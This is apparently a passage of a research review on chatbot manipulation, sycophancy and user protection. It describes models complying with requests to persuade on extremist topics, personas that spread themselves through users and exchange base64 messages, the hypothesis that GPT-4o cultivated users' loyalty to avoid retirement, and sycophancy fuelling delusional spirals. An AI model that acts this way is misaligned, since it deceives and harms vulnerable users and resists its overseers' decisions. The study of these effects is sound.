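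When the researchers in this study replaced the human participants with artificial ones, the model used manipulative cues more often. Rates from tests between machines, including those of Zaman and colleagues, may therefore be higher than the rates in conversations with people.

### When someone asks for manipulation

A person with bad intentions can also ask a model to manipulate people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models agree to do so. The researchers, several of whom work at the safety organisation FAR.AI, instructed models to persuade a user of claims ranging from harmless opinions about dessert to support for terrorism and other serious violence.

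On the plainly harmful topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro attempted it almost every time, compared with 35% for the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its rate fell to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one of which described the task as research. It fell to about 25% when they had the model reason for longer, which made no difference to the other two models. The low rates for GPT and Claude show that developers can train this behaviour out of a model, but it can return in a later version, as the rise between Gemini versions shows.

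These figures are about misuse, because the requester supplied the aim. The test recorded only whether the model tried to persuade, since testing whether such persuasion works would be unethical. The figures don't show whether a model has aims of its own, because a model could comply with every request without having any, or refuse them all while hiding some.

### What developers forbid and measure

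OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, also addresses misuse. The October 2025 version says OpenAI will not allow people to use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which is more relevant to models' own aims, says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It says models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the rules and the applicable instructions of OpenAI, developers and users.

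If training achieves this, the model will have no goals of its own to pursue at a user's expense. But it will still serve its operator's goals, because developers' instructions are part of the chain. Users then depend on the ban on manipulation to protect them from an operator like the one in the inbox test.

Other developers, including Anthropic and Meta, also mention manipulation or persuasion in their public documents, according to Akbulut and colleagues, but standards for measuring it are still at an early stage. The European Union's AI Act prohibits techniques that exploit people's vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues, however, count the attempt itself as a harm, since a developer can measure attempts before releasing a model.

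Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, as Kowal and colleagues describe it, found more attempts at manipulation than in earlier models but no evidence that they were more effective. Kowal and colleagues object that the odds of people changing sides had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they think the new model is probably more persuasive. The margins of error were so wide that the figures fit either a large increase or none, so they can't show whether the new model is more persuasive. Google's method also gives the model a covert goal, so it isn't designed to detect a model that has formed one itself.

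### Personas that seem to recruit their users

The boldest claim about models pursuing their own ends is about the personas they adopt. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand and found a recurring story. Around April 2025, a user reports that ChatGPT has "awakened" as a persona with its own name. The user and persona begin posting together, often about spirals and consciousness. Many pairs also share "seeds", prompts that bring out a similar persona for someone else, and "spores", files that let the same persona continue in another chat or on another company's model. Some campaign for AI rights.

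Lopez reports that nearly all the cases began with GPT-4o, that they became common soon after an update in late March 2025, and that most did not involve psychosis. The people most at risk seemed to be heavy users of cannabis or psychedelics, people with a mental illness or brain injury, and people drawn to mysticism. Lopez calls most of the personas parasitic because they reinforce a user's false beliefs and also get themselves copied.

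This seems to show several of the signs of strategy. The persona has a goal, its own survival, and pursues it through users who seem unusually open to it. Some pairs of personas exchanged messages in base64, an encoding that most people can't read at sight. But Lopez thinks the most likely explanation is that the pattern emerged mostly without a plan, through personas that are not usually malicious.

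Lopez's cases can't show how common this is, because she looked for accounts that were posting about personas, and a persona that never asked anyone to post would rarely have turned up. This selection alone can make personas appear to recruit users. Suppose 50 of 1,000 personas in private chats happen to ask the user to share them. If users post 20% of those 50 and 1% of the other 950, then 10 of the roughly 20 personas online will be ones that asked. A researcher reading Reddit would conclude that half of all personas ask to be shared, when the true share is 5%. People who copy a prompt from Reddit then draw from that mixture, so a larger share of the next group of personas will ask.

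Douglas develops this idea with concepts from the biology of parasites. He argues that the pattern of text and ideas is what gets copied, much like a virus, and that the persona is only a symptom. A persona could then be sincere about wanting friendship while belonging to a pattern that spreads by exploiting people. If he is right, personas that depend on a long private relationship should also do less harm than those that get users to post a lot, because the relationship has to last. Nobody has measured whether this prediction holds.

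Douglas also predicts that by late 2026 there should be distinct types of persona suited to different ways of spreading, and that decorative features such as spirals should be changing faster than useful ones such as asking for continuity. If the personas still all look alike, he says, selection is probably weak, which would count against his view. He admits that there may have been too few rounds of copying for such differences to appear, which makes the prediction easier to excuse if it fails.

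Neither account explains much about why people join in. The first commenter on Lopez's post suggests misguided altruism. Someone who believes that a conscious being is trapped and asking for help will naturally want to help it, and will post strange texts if that seems useful. Lopez replies that a parasite's host can be willing, and that the personas also make people feel more important. Both could be true of the same person. If the altruism explanation is right, users should stop spreading a persona once they stop believing that it is conscious, even if they still enjoy its company.

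### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored GPT-4o within days after users protested. Lopez at first thought GPT-4o was lucky that its users fought for it, but later suspected that it might not have been luck. If the model had cultivated its users' loyalty in order to survive, this would be the clearest case so far of a model pursuing a goal beyond pleasing its users.

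The users' statements suggest that they were attached to the model and angry at losing a choice. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts using the hashtag #keep4o over nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13% described depending on it for work. Posts with complaints about losing a choice were also more likely to mention users' rights, and Lai concludes that the forced change helped turn private grievances into collective protest. The sample covers only people who posted publicly, and some may have exaggerated their grief for an audience.

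Users have also protested changes to products that can't persuade anyone. Lai compares the campaign with the Reddit blackouts and other user revolts against social media companies. People can also become attached to a model that isn't scheming. Kirk and colleagues made people sadder to part with a chatbot just by adjusting its warmth. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user whose complaint drew 10,000 upvotes and who said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. People who feel helped like this have reason to protest even if the model hasn't manipulated them.

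OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some paying customers wanted more time to adjust and preferred its warmth. The company then removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) had called the decision to remove it a "calculated breach of trust". If GPT-4o was following a strategy for survival, the strategy delayed its removal by about six months.

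Conversations from before August 2025 would be better evidence than the protest. Campaigners could donate theirs, and researchers could check whether GPT-4o raised the subject of its own survival before the user did, and did so more often with lonely people. An experiment could go further by telling a chatbot, midway through a conversation with an attached user, that a company is about to retire a model. The model would be the chatbot's own in half of the conversations and a competitor's in the other half. A chatbot only echoing the user's distress should suggest a petition about equally often in both cases, but one trying to preserve itself should suggest it mainly when its own model is being retired.

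## How users are drawn in when nobody intends it

A chatbot can help someone become certain of something false even if it follows no strategy and nobody told it to persuade. A user's hint at a belief and a model's tendency to agree are enough. In a reinforcing spiral, the user and the model strengthen each other's commitment to a claim over a series of exchanges. In single-session experiments, people felt surer they were in the right when a chatbot took their side than when it criticised them. Psychiatrists have described people who became deluded over weeks or months of heavy chatbot use, but nobody knows how many would have become ill anyway.

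### One exchange at a time

In a hypothetical case, a retired bookkeeper suspects that winning lottery numbers follow a pattern. He asks a chatbot whether statisticians might have missed one, and his wording shows which answer he wants. The chatbot calls this a perceptive question and mentions that lottery machines can have faults. Taking this as a well-informed outsider's opinion, he sends three months of results with the pattern marked. This gives the chatbot more to agree with. It suggests a name for his method, and by evening he is asking how much to bet.

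The model's agreement grows partly because it writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. Once the conversation includes a reply calling the pattern promising, more encouragement fits better than a sudden objection. Training on approval adds to this tendency. The bookkeeper's questions also contribute, because someone who asks how a method works gets an explanation of it, and the reasons it can't work may never come up.

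He mistakes the chatbot's agreement for independent confirmation. If a friend had found the same pattern without hearing about it from him, that would be some evidence. But the chatbot agreed because of his hint, so its reply adds little to what he told it.

An initial objection from the chatbot doesn't always prevent this. If the chatbot first says that lottery draws are random, and the bookkeeper keeps rephrasing his question until it agrees with him, he may believe he has won the argument. He may even decide that the first answer was an official line and that he has now uncovered the truth.

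*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, addresses people who believe that their conversations have made a chatbot conscious. It quotes someone with no history of mental illness who had a psychotic episode about a week after first using a chatbot and took months to recover. They had been playing with the idea that the chatbot was conscious, and only later realised that they had been asking leading questions and that the chatbot had answered accordingly.

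The essay's author guesses that models mirror the user's mood rather than setting out to deceive. A commenter from the company AE Studio reported unpublished experiments that fit this guess. Strengthening internal features associated with deception made models deny having experiences, and suppressing those features made the models claim to have experiences. If the result holds up, it suggests that models' claims of awakening aren't ordinary lies, though they could still be false.

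Starting a new conversation would normally remove the earlier encouragement, but a chatbot with memory may carry it over. When the bookkeeper asks for help with his household budget a week later, the chatbot may set aside money for his lottery method.

### The arithmetic of agreement

The bookkeeper can become fairly confident even if no single reply impresses him much. Suppose he starts by giving the pattern a 1% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 99. Each new piece of evidence should multiply those odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the pattern were real than if it were not.

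He assumes that the chatbot is three times as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one. Five agreements then multiply his odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243. The odds become 243 to 99, a probability of about 71%.

He has multiplied correctly, but the 3 may be wrong. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the pattern was real, each agreement should multiply the odds by 1, and his answer after five agreements should still be 1%.

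A warier user might multiply her odds by only 1.2 each time the chatbot agrees, which would be correct if it agreed with 96% of true claims and 80% of false ones. But thirty such agreements, which take a month at one conversation a day, multiply her odds by about 237 and bring her confidence to about 71% as well.

She wrongly counts every agreement as new evidence. A model that has agreed once will probably agree again when the same person asks about the same claim, particularly if it can see its earlier answer. If the first agreement determines all the others, the thirty together count as a single factor of 1.2, and she should believe the claim at 1.2%. Long use matters because trusting the model slightly too much does little harm in one conversation, but the effect compounds over thirty.

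### A simulated spiral

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who always apply this updating rule correctly. Each user starts out 50% confident that vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are. In each of 100 rounds, she says either that vaccines are safe or that they aren't, more often choosing the opinion she finds more likely. The chatbot draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and tells her one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, inventing a fact if necessary.

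The user believes that the chatbot is impartial, so each fact she hears multiplies or divides her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. Once she has heard twelve more facts against vaccines than for them, she is over 99% sure that they are dangerous, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral. This happens in fewer than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot, but in half of those with a chatbot that is always sycophantic, depending on which opinion the user happens to voice first. Even when only one reply in ten is sycophantic, the rate is clearly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

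Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, to separate the effect of agreement from the effect of falsehood. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate of making up facts.

They then prevented the sycophantic chatbot from inventing anything. This reduced the number of spirals but did not end them, because the chatbot could still choose which fact to mention. When the user voices the false opinion, an impartial chatbot gives her a fact supporting it 40% of the time. A truthful sycophant has two facts to choose from, and it fails to find a supporting one only if both point towards the truth, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). It therefore supports her false opinion 64% of the time without telling her anything untrue.

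The "ideal" user of the title calculates perfectly, but she starts with a false belief about how the chatbot picks its facts, and that belief is the main cause of the spiral. She also has nobody else to ask, whereas a real person can talk to a doctor. The simulation shows that a spiral doesn't require careless reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often real conversations go this way.

### What taking the user's side does

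*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that real people also judge their own conduct differently depending on whether a chatbot sides with them. The researchers first measured, between March and August 2025, how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Companies have since replaced many of those models.

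When people asked for personal advice, human answers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, although the community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. When given statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

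The paper's summary says that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", but that figure appears to be the average of the three differences in percentage points. It understates the gap on ordinary advice questions, where models endorsed the user more than twice as often as people did. However, these rates cover only replies that clearly took a side, which for a typical model were 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice.

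In three experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to an AI reply that either affirmed or disapproved of the user's behaviour. The first two used dilemmas from the Reddit forum, where the community had judged each poster to be in the wrong. The table shows how much ratings after affirmation differed from those after disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

| What participants did | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
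|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined being the poster and read a reply in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Did the same, but believed that the reply came from a person or from an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect also appeared in participants' letters to the other person in the conflict. 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50% after affirming ones. This may be partly because the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective.

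These differences are larger than the effect of sycophancy alone, because nobody in the experiments received a neutral reply. For the live chat in their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as the opposite. People rated how right they had been at about 5.2 after the first version and 4.2 after the second. If they would have said 4.9 without any chatbot, affirmation added only 0.3 points and disapproval took away 0.7. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as agreement.

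It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts. Some participants may have behaved well, in which case the affirming chatbot was right and the other one misled them. The first two experiments avoid this problem if we accept the Reddit community's verdict, but their participants only imagined themselves in the situation.

Participants rated affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return to the same source with similar questions. In a spiral, this preference would bring the user back for the next round. But each participant had only one session, so the experiments can't show whether anyone would return or keep growing more certain.

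### Flattery without agreement

*The AI's Poker Face* seems to point the other way, since it found that sycophancy was nearly universal and had no detectable link with changes of opinion. Its 616 British participants rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The model was told to defend one position, told to defend the opposite one, or given no position.

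Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model was assigned that position and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it was assigned the opposite one. With no assigned position, the model still moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough". An AI judge found sycophancy in 98% of the conversations without an assigned position and in 87% of the others. Participants in sycophantic conversations felt the model agreed with them more, felt better about the conversation and found the model more persuasive than other participants did, but there was no detectable difference in how much their opinions changed.

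Only about 40 of the 452 conversations contained no sycophancy, so there was little to compare the rest with. The estimated link between sycophancy and opinion had a margin of error of about half a point either way, so *The AI's Poker Face* could have missed an effect as large as the 0.37-point shift. The paper also tested whether sycophancy pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, which is closer to what happens in a spiral. If anything, people in sycophantic conversations moved slightly towards the middle, though this could be chance. This is reasonable evidence against strong entrenchment within ten minutes, but sycophancy wasn't randomly assigned, so the model may have flattered people most when it was arguing against them.

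The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. The judge in the feminism experiment counted a reply as sycophantic when the model softened its disagreement so much that the user's view went unchallenged. A chatbot can praise a woman's thoughtful question and still argue gently against her view, and the argument may determine what she ends up believing. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the chatbot agreed with the user on the matter they were discussing. The same researchers found that a warm style made no clear difference to how right people felt, compared with a machine-like one. A spiral therefore probably requires the chatbot to agree with the claim itself. A friendly manner may still help a false claim gain acceptance, as Liao and Sundar found with health information.

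### Delusions during heavy use

The most serious reported spirals ended in delusions. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. By late 2025, the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling, and reporters had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

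Psychiatrists usually call these cases AI-associated delusions, a term that doesn't commit them to a cause. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions by design?*, warn that conversations with chatbots may validate people's beliefs that they are persecuted or specially important. Most of the clinical evidence comes from individual stories. In an earlier paper, Morrin and others collected 20 cases from media reports, in which people often believed in a spiritual awakening, a conscious AI or a romance with an AI. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through such an experience.

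Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose that chatbots strengthen delusions through a combination of imitating the user's wording, producing content about the user's own life and ideas, and validating what the user believes. In one case, a man asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food. It praised how observant he was and claimed to find references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend and intelligence agencies. A human friend would probably have objected, or at least grown tired of the subject, but a chatbot can continue for as long as the user does. Another man, a 47-year-old with no previous mental illness, spent over 300 hours in such conversations.

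There is evidence for each feature on its own. In 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, for example, the model adapted its language mostly to the user's first message, while users gradually drifted towards the model's language. But nobody has tested whether the features together cause delusions, and Augustin and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of transcripts. According to the summary by Augustin and colleagues, it covers 19 people and 391,562 messages, over 45% of which contained delusional content. Conversations tended to continue after the chatbot expressed romantic interest or endorsed a delusion. Endorsement may have kept people talking, but people who were already absorbed may also have drawn more endorsement from the chatbot.

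The best source on ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?*, which looked for potentially disempowering replies in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Some replies emphatically validated stories of persecution or grandiose identities. In others, Claude wrote complete personal messages for users, who appeared to send them word for word. Severe cases were rare overall but substantially more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Potentially disempowering replies also became more common over time, though the rise alone doesn't show whether the model or its users had changed.

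These sources count different things, so their figures can't be compared directly.

| Source | What it counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | People with possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in a given week | 0.07% |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Conversations with severe potential to disempower | 1.5 million conversations | Fewer than 0.1% |
| Moore and colleagues | Sycophantic replies | Chatbot messages to 19 people who reported harm | Over 70% |
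| Human Line Project | Cases of delusional spiralling | Unknown | Almost 300 |

OpenAI has more than 800 million weekly users, so its percentage comes to over half a million people a week. That number doesn't show how many of them became ill because of the chatbot. The figure for Claude is a rate per conversation, so it doesn't show how many people were at risk. A thousand severe conversations could come from a thousand people who each had one or from ten people who each had a hundred. The Claude figure also reflects what a conversation might do, because the researchers had only the transcripts and didn't measure what users came to believe.

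The 70% figure has no comparison group. Sycophancy may be almost as common in the conversations of heavy users who come to no harm, and the feminism experiment found some sycophancy in nearly every conversation. To learn whether sycophancy is more common in harmful use, researchers would need transcripts from equally heavy users who were not harmed.

### How much of this chatbots cause

Sceptics point out that people with psychosis have long built new technology, from radio to satellites, into their delusions. The 2025 commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* argues on these grounds that the condition is probably not a new illness. But it concedes that chatbots differ in an important way from books and films, which don't answer back.

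Heavy chatbot use may also be an early symptom of mental illness rather than a cause. Someone who is becoming ill may sleep badly, avoid other people and spend the night talking with a chatbot. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in the early stages of a first psychotic episode often type their strange experiences into search engines, and that chatbots can now take the place of search. The review found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on invented patients.

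Even a well-documented case is hard to interpret. Augustin and colleagues describe the first published clinical report, by Pierre and others, of a new psychosis associated with a chatbot. The patient recovered, then relapsed after going back to the chatbot. The patient had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, so the relapse isn't clear evidence that the chatbot was a cause.

Coincidence alone would produce many cases of psychosis among chatbot users. Suppose 2 in 10,000 people became psychotic for the first time each year regardless of chatbots. Among 800 million users, that would be 160,000 people a year, and many would have been talking with a chatbot when they fell ill. A few hundred documented cases can't show that the total has risen. *Playing with the dials of belief* presumes that AI-associated delusions are infrequent, but only provisionally, because nobody has done the epidemiological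 studies.

Chatbots may still harm people already at risk. Stevie Chancellor, one of the researchers on the project with the 19 users, said in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that AI can set off the downward spiral but doesn't create the biological conditions for delusions. A person may live with such a vulnerability for decades without falling ill. If months of agreement from a chatbot turn a passing suspicion into a delusion, the chatbot has contributed to the illness, even though the vulnerability came first.

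Companies could settle much of this. OpenAI already estimates how many users show signs of psychosis or mania each week. It could give a random 10 million users a version of its model that agrees less readily, leave another 10 million with the usual version, and compare the rates after some months. If 7,000 people (0.07%) with the usual version showed signs in a given week and 6,000 (0.06%) with the less agreeable one did, the gap would be far too large to be chance. The company would have to judge both groups in the same way, using only what users wrote, because the two versions would write differently.

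Another sceptical argument is that long use can harm people, but that dependence is a greater danger than persuasion. On this view, it is hard to change someone's mind in one conversation, and the effects fade, whereas a person who relies on a chatbot for company keeps coming back. This fits the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where the effects faded, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where the effect of personal conversations on reliance grew.

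But even single conversations had a large immediate effect in those political experiments. The two dangers also overlap. A user who confides in a chatbot instead of her sister loses someone who would have told her she was wrong, so nobody contradicts the chatbot when it agrees with her.

### Why knowing about sycophancy may not protect a user

Torres and Allan Brooks, who had come to believe that he had made a mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them. According to Chandra and colleagues, both men continued to spiral anyway. The researchers therefore simulated a user who knows about sycophancy. She starts out thinking that the chatbot could be sycophantic to any degree and revises her estimate based on how often it agrees with her.

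This knowledge made catastrophic spirals much rarer. When between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates they declined, because so much agreement made the sycophancy obvious. A chatbot that is honest about half the time is the hardest to deal with, since the user has good reason to listen to it but can't tell which replies are honest.

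There is a mathematical limit to how often this user can be misled. Someone who starts from even odds and has an accurate idea of how a source might behave can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the degrees of sycophancy they thought possible. Knowing about sycophancy would therefore protect nearly everyone if their knowledge were this complete and they used it perfectly. Chandra and colleagues rightly add that even a small risk matters when a billion people use chatbots.

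Real users know much less. The bookkeeper may have read that chatbots flatter people, but he doesn't know how often his own chatbot agrees with false claims, or that its thirtieth agreement adds almost nothing to its first. He may think he is being careful when he counts each agreement at 1.2, but he will still reach 71%.

He can't reliably find out by asking the chatbot, either. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* mentions a conversation in which GPT-4o agreed with a user that it was too agreeable. If he tells it to be brutally honest, it may criticise everything instead, which the essay points out is no more useful than praising everything. If a chatbot condemns nine out of ten good ideas and nine out of ten bad ones, its criticism also leaves the odds that an idea is good unchanged.

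General distrust of AI doesn't seem to protect people much from sycophantic advice. In the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted the same advice less when they believed an AI had written it, but it affected their judgement of themselves about as much either way. This is only indirect evidence, because knowing that advice comes from an AI is different from knowing that the AI is sycophantic. Participants who thought their adviser was objective were more strongly affected, and many described an affirming chatbot as fair or honest.

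In the research that Chandra and colleagues review, some users became more sceptical once they detected sycophancy, while others accepted it. One said that the chatbot was manipulating people, but "just not in a bad way".

Checking facts may not be enough either. When the simulated user knew about sycophancy, a sycophantic chatbot that stated only true facts caused more spirals than one that made things up, probably because selected facts are harder to recognise as flattery than invented ones. If the bookkeeper checks what the chatbot has told him about faulty drawing machines and finds it all correct, he will probably trust it more, even though it never mentioned the thousands of draws in which his pattern failed.

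## What helps users notice and correct undue influence

A good protection against manipulation makes misleading advice less influential without making people reject accurate advice. Many experiments test only whether it reduces influence. They give every participant a misleading or one-sided chatbot, protect some of them, and count the protection as a success if those participants change their beliefs less. Making people distrust all advice would produce the same result.

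Suppose a misleading argument and an accurate one each move an unprotected user's belief by 10 points. One protection makes users distrust everything, and another helps them judge which arguments are sound.

| Protection | Shift after a misleading argument | Shift after an accurate argument |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Blanket distrust | 5 | 5 |
| Better judgement | 5 | 9 |

An experimenter who tests only the misleading argument will find that better judgement and blanket distrust each halve its effect. But if 80 out of 100 conversations contain accurate arguments and the rest contain misleading ones, an unprotected user moves an average of 6 points towards the truth per conversation. Better judgement raises this to 6.2 points, while blanket distrust lowers it to 3. The gain from better judgement is small because most of the advice was already good. Better judgement would also be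 worse than no protection if it reduced the effect of accurate arguments by more than 1.25 points.

Misinformation researchers use signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, to study how people judge news. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* explains that the method distinguishes how well a person can tell true news from false, often called discernment, from a general tendency to call news true or false regardless of its accuracy. Someone who used to believe 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, and now believes 60% and 20%, has become more suspicious but no more discerning. Researchers can detect this only if they show people true headlines as well as false ones.

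### A warning before the conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Reed Orchinik and David Rand, September 2026) reports two experiments on a short warning, with 3,208 American participants in total. Some participants first read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that they sometimes make honest mistakes. They also read that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may "present information in a biased or selective way". Every participant then had one conversation of at least three exchanges with a model that usually argued against their initial view.

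In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with 1,992 people, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions with 1,216 people, and a third group also learned which side the model would take. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%. The general warning reduced the change by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and by 3.2 points in the second, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

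Telling people which side the model would take had no detectable added effect. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice about the chatbot's aim worked much better than a label saying only that it was an AI. Both results make sense if people benefit from learning that a chatbot may have a motive but gain little more from knowing which side it is on.

Neither experiment tested whether the warning also reduced persuasion by accurate arguments, because no participants talked with a balanced model. Orchinik and Rand found that the warning lowered trust in generative AI in general by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. They take this as a sign that the protection was specific to persuasion, but a person can report the same trust in AI as before and still discount everything this particular chatbot writes.

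The warned participants may also have resisted some good arguments. Most of the topics had reasonable arguments on both sides, and the warning's effect did not vary detectably across the 32 comparisons the researchers combined, which included both the factual and the emotional versions of the housing chatbot. If the warning had improved people's judgement, it might have weakened the emotional appeals more than the factual ones, although a model can also mislead with selected facts. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and the researchers measured attitudes only immediately after the conversation.

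### Inoculation

Inoculation builds people's resistance to a manipulative tactic by exposing them to a weakened form of it beforehand. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) recounts McGuire's main finding that showing people weak attacks on a belief, along with the answers, protected the belief better than giving them more reasons for it.

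Someone who has only heard reasons to brush their teeth after every meal has no reply ready when a stranger claims that brushing wears teeth away. Inoculation means showing them a weak version of that claim and its rebuttal beforehand, so that they know the belief can be attacked and have some practice in defending it. According to a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, the protection also extends to arguments that the inoculation did not cover.

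McGuire's method protected one belief at a time, whereas recent versions teach people to recognise a manipulative technique wherever it appears. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested short videos about five techniques, including scapegoating and false dilemmas. Each video warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explains what is wrong with the technique, and gives a harmless example, such as an incoherent argument from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The researchers also ran videos as YouTube ads, which about 5.4 million people saw at roughly five cents a view, and viewers became better at identifying manipulative content.

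Inoculation seems to improve discernment a little on average. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis, found a gain of 0.20 standard deviations, which would place the average inoculated person ahead of about 58% of uninoculated people. It found no clear reduction in people's intention to share misinformation. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), another meta-analysis, covering 33 experiments and 37,075 participants, found that inoculation improved discernment without causing general distrust.

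The online game *Bad News*, one of the best-known treatments, may work mainly by making people suspicious. Players take the role of someone who produces misinformation. Basol and others tested the game with false tweets and three true ones, but left the true tweets out of their report. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham later re-analysed the data with the true tweets included, along with four other data sets on inoculation. In all five, the treatment made people more likely to call a tweet false but no better at telling which tweets were false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports a new experiment with a similar result. The favourable meta-analyses could still be right on average, since they cover many different treatments.

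In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, people inoculated with advice about judging accuracy became slightly better at spotting false statements in favour of delaying climate action, by about 0.11 standard deviations. Their judgement of true statements changed little, though the margins of error don't rule out a loss about as large as that gain.

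Recognising a manipulative tactic does not necessarily help people judge what is true. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five studies with 7,286 participants in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify the tactic. It improved their judgement of truth only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy. This makes sense because true messages can be emotional too. For example, a doctor who tells a patient that his smoking frightens her is appealing to emotion, but her warning is accurate.

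The skill may not carry over well to ordinary reading either. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, inoculation reduced engagement with emotionally manipulative posts only when researchers had written the posts and the feed contained no other kind of manipulation. It made no difference with real tweets. A chatbot conversation resembles the real feed in that any manipulative replies are likely to appear among many helpful ones.

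How long inoculation lasts depends partly on its form. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports five experiments with 11,759 people, in which texts and videos could remain effective for a month while games faded faster. Reminders designed to strengthen memory restored some of the lost effect. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* summarises earlier work by Maertens and others, in which the benefit of a 15-minute game disappeared within two months but lasted three months among people who took repeated tests. Repeated tests may work as reminders, so researchers who test the same people every few weeks could overestimate how long the effect of a single treatment lasts.

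Nearly all of this research concerns posts and headlines rather than conversations with chatbots. Komissarov proposes extending it to AI through courses in which students encounter a model's failures, including sycophantic praise, and learn to decide whether to accept each answer, check it or take it to an expert. His central claim is that people who have been fooled by a model are more resistant than people who have only heard about AI errors. He reports that his own students moved from enthusiasm to frustration and then to more selective trust, but these are informal observations without a comparison group, and he describes the application to AI as empirically untested.

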